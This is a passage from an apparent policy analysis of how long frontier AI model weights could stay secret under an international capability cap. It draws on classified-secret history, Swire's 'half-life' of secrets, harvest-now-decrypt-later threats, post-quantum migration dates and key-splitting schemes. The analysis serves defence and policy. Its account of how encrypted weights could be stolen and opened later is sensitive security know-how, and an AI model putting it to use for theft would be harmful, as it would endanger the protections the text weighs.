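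Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that set up voluntary government previews of powerful new models. The government classified the threshold that determines which models are covered, but left the weights in private hands. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences for new models. The firm thinks models covered for their hacking ability are strong candidates for export controls. An earlier export rule covered some weights, but the government rescinded it in 2025, and Wilson Sonsini expects a replacement. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which ones were covered.

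Some weights might already be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model could be "born secret" if anyone can retrieve nuclear weapons information from it. For a closed model whose owner can block answers containing that information, they think the law might apply only to those answers. That distinction would matter little after a theft, because the thief could remove the safeguards. If a court treated a model's weights as Restricted Data, their secrecy would have no automatic end date, which would fit an open-ended halt better than the 2009 order does. But the company would then hold nuclear secrets on commercial servers, and many of its staff would probably lack the necessary clearance.

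A law that stopped companies from publishing their own weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Punishing theft, which is already a crime, would raise less constitutional doubt.

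Governments could also copy how they handle nuclear hazards, without changing the secrecy rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, with independent examiners inside the companies. Under a cap, governments could use these levels to require the strongest protection for models at the capability ceiling, whoever owns them.

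### How long secrets have lasted

Information can stay officially classified long after other countries have it, as the hydrogen bomb shows. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the basic American design in early 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same principle in November 1955, less than five years later. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

The American public took longer to learn the principle. In 1979, the writer Howard Morland worked it out from public sources and interviews for an article in *The Progressive* magazine. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article appeared that November, 28 years after Teller and Ulam's work.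 Many details of the design are still Restricted Data, 75 years after that work.

Other famous secrets show the same gap between what rivals knew and what the public knew.

| Secret | Time until a rival state had it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| The hydrogen bomb principle (1951) | Under 5 years | 28 years |
| Britain's reading of German Enigma messages (1940) | About 2 years | About 34 years |
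| America's reading of wartime Soviet cables (1946) | About 2 years | 49 years |

Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept the breaking of Enigma secret from the public until the 1970s, but one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. In the late 1940s, Moscow also learned from its agents that Americans were reading its cables. The United States kept that codebreaking secret for decades afterward, even though the Soviet Union, the country it most wanted to hide it from, already knew.

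For weights, the relevant date is when a rival obtained the secret, since a foreign government that stole a model would have no reason to publish it. All three secrets reached a rival well before a ten-year cap would have ended. The sample is biased, however, because secrets that no rival ever obtained are less famous. The hydrogen bomb is also weaker evidence than the other two, because Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the principle largely by themselves, and nobody could work out a model's weights that way.

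Large leaks have ended secrecy even faster. One document Snowden took was a court order, dated 25 April 2013, requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. It was marked to stay secret until April 2038, but the Guardian published it on 5 June 2013, about six weeks after it was issued. The wider programme had been running under such orders since 2006, so it had stayed secret for about seven years.

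One person with broad access can also expose many secrets at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. According to an essay from the American think tank AFPC, the total from the period of Snowden and Chelsea Manning, the soldier who supplied WikiLeaks, may have been two million. The essay concludes that leakers had overtaken spies as an insider threat and that the system for protecting classified information was fundamentally broken. Those leaks involved huge numbers of files, much as the theft of a large model would.

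In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked them online. The leak shows how quickly weights can get out if an agreement lets many outside inspectors or researchers hold copies. It is a poor guide to how long weights would stay secret on guarded servers, because Meta had already sent copies outside the company.

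### Swire's shrinking half-life

The law professor Peter Swire, who served on a group that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden's leaks, thinks secrets now come out sooner than they used to. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), he argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more may now last only months or a few years. He gives three reasons:

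- **Technology:** Leakers can publish online without persuading a newspaper, and outsiders can piece secrets together from scattered data. Amateur astronomers, for example, track spy satellites.
- **People:** Agencies rely on contractors and technical specialists who may feel little loyalty to them. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company said more than 90% of its employees would.
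- **Methods of spying:** Cold War agencies often listened passively from outside Soviet territory. They now break into the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, which risks detection and gives insiders a reason to object.

Swire uses "half-life" loosely, but it has an exact meaning. If half of a group of secrets come out within H years, and the yearly risk is constant, the chance that one of them is still secret after t years is

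0.5^(t/H)

The table applies this to a ten-year cap.

| Half-life | Yearly rate of exposure | Exposed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 75% |
| 25 years | 2.7% | 24% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 13% |
| 135 years | 0.5% | 5% |

Weights would need a half-life of about 135 years to have a 95% chance of staying secret for ten years. Even if Swire is wrong and secrets still have a half-life of 25 or 50 years, that is far shorter than weights would need. A company would have to protect its weights much better than governments protect a typical secret.

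Swire may well overstate how far the half-life has fallen, because he relies on prominent leaks and doesn't count the secrets that never leaked. Governments also produce far more secret documents than they once did. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway 2021) describes the American secrecy system as larger and faster-growing than ever. An agency that keeps ten times as many secrets will have ten times as many leaks, even if each secret lasts as long as before.

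Many of those documents may not deserve protection. Hathaway cites a congressman's statement at a 2016 hearing that, by various estimates, 50 to 90% of classified material is wrongly labelled. Staff who see harmless papers stamped secret every day may handle them carelessly, so leaks of such papers are weak evidence of how long a closely guarded file would stay secret.

Swire also groups publication with theft by foreign states. His opening example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers took personnel records on 22 million people but did not publish them. American officials attributed the breach to China. Secrets may never have had a long half-life against rival states, since spies were already stealing them from Los Alamos long before the internet.

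Events since 2015 offer Swire some support. Besides the Shadow Brokers' release, the airman Jack Teixeira posted secret military documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, some only weeks old. Schneier (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, quotes a more cautious claim from Swire's finished paper, that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years are increasingly prone to leak. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that the lifespan of secrets has generally fallen to months or a few years.

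Swire's reasons apply only partly to weights. Nobody can reconstruct a model from scattered clues, and a company's own model doesn't have to run on other people's phones. The weights wouldn't expose any wrongdoing, so a whistleblower would have little reason to publish them. But AI companies recruit from the same workforce Swire describes. Some employees believe strongly that powerful models should be open to everyone, and one of them with access to the weights could do as much damage as a spy.

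Swire advises agencies to apply a "front-page test", judging a secret programme by how the public would react if it came out. An agency that does this can prepare an explanation or decline to start the programme. The equivalent for a company planning to train a model at the capability ceiling would be to ask beforehand whether the agreement could survive theft of the weights.

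## Encrypted copies stolen now and opened later

Companies usually encrypt model weights when they store or move them, so a thief who copies the file may get only scrambled data. The thief can keep it until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. If companies were racing to build more capable models, the stolen one would probably be worthless by then, but under a ten-year cap, a file copied in the first year could still be worth opening in the eighth.

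### How companies encrypt weights

AES-256, a common cipher for stored files, encrypts and decrypts a file with the same 256-bit key. The company encrypts the weights with a random data key, encrypts that key with a master key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the file. It can then protect thousands of files by guarding a few master keys.

When a company sends weights between data centres, the two machines must agree on a key over a line that someone may be tapping. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each machine has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays secret. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Someone could break RSA if they could quickly find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Once the machines share a key, they encrypt the weights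 with AES. Some storage systems also use RSA to encrypt the key that protects the stored data.

Weights have to be unencrypted while in use, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model. Encryption therefore protects disks, backups and network links, but does little against an intruder who controls the machine running the model.

### A theft that looks harmless

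In 2022, hackers copied customers' encrypted password vaults from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. LastPass said it would take millions of years to guess a strong master password, but some customers had weak ones. American investigators later linked the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024 to the stolen vaults. Changing a master password after the breach did not protect the copies the hackers already had.

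Intelligence agencies were storing encrypted messages to decrypt later long before the internet. The United States collected Soviet cables during the Second World War before it could read them, and the decrypted messages exposed Klaus Fuchs in 1949.

For weights, the thief needs both the file and a way to open it, but not at the same time. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of copying the encrypted file and a 1% chance each year of getting the key. If both had to happen in the same year, the chance of a usable theft over ten years would be about 0.5%. If the thief can wait, it is

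(1 - 0.95^10) × (1 - 0.99^10) = 40% × 9.6% = 3.8%

which uses up most of a 5% budget.

An owner who discovers that only an encrypted copy was stolen may report that nothing was lost. But from then on, the cap depends on keeping a 32-byte key secret. A person could memorise the key as 64 characters, and it could be sent out in a hundredth of a second even under the strict limit on outgoing data calculated earlier, 3.2 kilobytes a second. Signatories should require owners to report stolen encrypted copies so that inspectors can account for them when estimating breakout time.

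A thief who decrypts the copy eight years into a ten-year cap gains only two years of use, but under a halt with no end date the gain might be decades.

### What a quantum computer could break

A large quantum computer could open some stolen files without anyone stealing a key. It would use Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, to work out RSA and elliptic-curve private keys from the public ones. A spy who had recorded an encrypted transfer of weights could then recover the AES key that the two machines had agreed on and decrypt the whole file. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

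AES-256 should withstand quantum attacks. The best known one, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search from 2^256 steps to about 2^128. At a billion steps a second, that would take roughly 10^22 years. NIST's slides from March 2026 (Regenscheid 2026) keep ciphers of this kind approved and use AES-256 as the benchmark for the highest category of post-quantum security. So the danger to a stolen file depends mainly on how its owner protected the key. If the owner used only AES keys and carried them between sites by hand, a quantum computer would do little to help the thief.

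Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break RSA, and forecasts of when one will exist differ widely. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) links to a report from October that cites forecasts of five to seven years and an estimate of 20 to 40 years from the cryptographer Adam Back. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million.

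### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has left the change too late. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. The organisation is already late if

x + y > z

If a company must keep weights secret for ten years and needs three years to replace its encryption, the last file it encrypts with the old method, in year three, must stay secure until year 13. If someone can break that method in year eight, the company should have started replacing it five years ago. If the forecasts of five to seven years are right, the company is six to eight years late. If Back's estimate is right, it has at least seven years to spare.

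The total of 13 years applies if the cap begins when the replacement is finished, or if each file must stay secret for ten years from the day the company encrypts it. If a ten-year cap starts today and has a fixed end, no file needs protecting after year ten, so a break in the encryption in year 11 does no harm. A break in year eight still does harm if a thief already has an encrypted copy, however quickly the company replaces its encryption.

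Faster replacement reduces the chance of such a theft. If a thief has a 5% chance each year of copying the file, the chance of losing a vulnerable copy is 14% during a three-year replacement and 2.5% during a six-month one.

### The official dates

The US government has set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography (public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers), and it revised several of those dates in 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June, and NIST published its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October.

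| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |
| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, so their use is discouraged but still allowed |
| 31 December 2031 | The most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum digital signatures |
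| After 2035 | NIST disallows the old methods |

The NSA sets the rule for national security purchases. NIST's final version deprecates the old methods at every approved key size after 2030, and in that respect it is stricter than the 2024 draft, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The earlier federal target for completing the move was 2035.

Companies protecting their own commercial models do not have to meet these dates, though those that sell to the government may soon have to. Cooley's *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities* (2026) explains that the June order also calls for a proposed rule requiring federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

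A company that followed NIST's timetable could still expose its weights. If a cap began in January 2028, the company could still be using RSA almost eight years later, and spies could have recorded every transfer until then. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that systems protecting long-lived secrets should get earlier attention. Weights under a cap belong in that group.

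Three years may be too short for a large organisation. NIST expects the move to post-quantum encryption to take 10 to 20 years across all the technology in use, and the Government Accountability Office found in October that none of 24 federal agencies had fully completed the preparations it reviewed, EconoTimes reports. If replacement takes 10 to 20 years, Mosca's sum for a ten-year secret rises to 20 to 30 years. But that estimate covers old equipment and thousands of suppliers, so a company that keeps its weights at a few sites could change the encryption on that one file much sooner.

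### What AI found in late 2026

Attackers may be able to break older encryption methods without quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The agency did not name the companies or the methods at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

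Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter, reports that the companies did not say which methods are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer, but did say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advising people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

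*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes American officials as saying that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That should reassure someone sending a credit card number more than someone guarding a file for ten years, because a thief can store the encrypted file and wait. An attack that is too expensive in 2026 may be affordable in 2034.

The replacements are under study too. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based cryptography, while the other three support its security. Independent cryptographers said the attack would need far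 more computing power than existing attacks, which are already out of reach, Sabin reports. Anthropic still said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards' long-term security.

AI is making discoveries like these, so it seems unwise to treat z as a date that quantum engineers can forecast. A yearly chance of a break may be more realistic. If a public-key method has a 5% chance of being broken each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%. If the chance that a thief copies the file and the locked key in that time is also 40%, the risk of a usable theft is about 16%, three times the budget. A cap might slow the discovery of new attacks by preventing stronger models, but people could keep searching with the permitted ones, and the cap would not by itself limit quantum computers.

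A company can combine an older public-key method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST warns that such hybrids can add cost, complexity and security risks. The company could instead avoid public-key methods altogether by carrying AES keys between sites by hand. This would be impractical across the whole internet, but a company with three or four secure buildings could manage it, and it would fit the SL5 draft's plan to move large files on encrypted disks.

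BagheeraAltered reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to make the switch themselves between January and June 2027, starting with their critical systems. That would cut the replacement time to about six months, but it would not protect anything spies recorded before the switch.

### Who holds the key

Companies often keep master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys internally and is designed never to release them. Someone who steals a backup disk then can't open the encrypted file on it. But an intruder with the right account can still ask the module to unlock the data key, so the company has to watch and limit those requests for as long as the cap lasts.

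A company can also split a key among several people or organisations. With a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, it could, for example, create five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. A thief with only two learns nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. If each share has an independent 10% chance of being stolen over ten years, the chance that a thief gets at least three is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a key that one person holds. The chance of losing the key by accident is also 0.9% if each holder has an independent 10% chance of losing their share.

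The holders can lower the risk further by issuing new shares of the same key every year and destroying the old ones. A thief would then have to collect three shares in a single year, and the ten-year risk would fall to about 0.01%.

Under a cap, the United States, China and other parties could each hold a share of the decryption key, so that no single government could decrypt the weights. This would work well for a model kept offline until the agreement ends, but much less well for one that serves customers every day, because the machines running it would need to hold the key or the decrypted weights.

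### Changing or destroying a key

Changing the key protects only copies that the company encrypts afterwards. A copy stolen earlier still opens with the old key, and its weights are still valuable because the model has not changed. Many commercial services change only the master key and keep the same data key, so a data key stolen years later would also open the earlier copy.

To lower the risk, the company must encrypt the weights again with a new data key and destroy every copy of the old one. In the earlier example, if it did this every year, the thief would have to steal the file and its key in the same year, and the ten-year risk would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%. If it kept the old keys to open old backups, the risk would stay near 3.8%. Any old key the company keeps therefore needs guarding until the cap ends.

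Destroying keys could also make it easier to delete a model. In the earlier example, each of 200 copies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being missed, which left an 18% chance that at least one survived. If every copy were encrypted and only three devices held the key, the chance of missing a key would be 0.3%. Destroying the keys would also make stolen encrypted copies useless, which wiping the company's disks cannot do. This assumes nobody saved the key or an unencrypted copy, and a saved key would be even harder for inspectors to rule out than a hidden disk.

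Destroying an encryption key doesn't protect a stolen copy if the thief can later calculate the key. Modern internet connections use temporary keys and discard them after each session, so stealing a server's long-term key later does not reveal old traffic. But a thief who recorded the session has the public messages that the machines used to agree on the temporary key. If, in year eight, someone finds a practical way to solve the mathematical problem protecting that key, the thief can calculate it from those messages, even though both machines deleted it.
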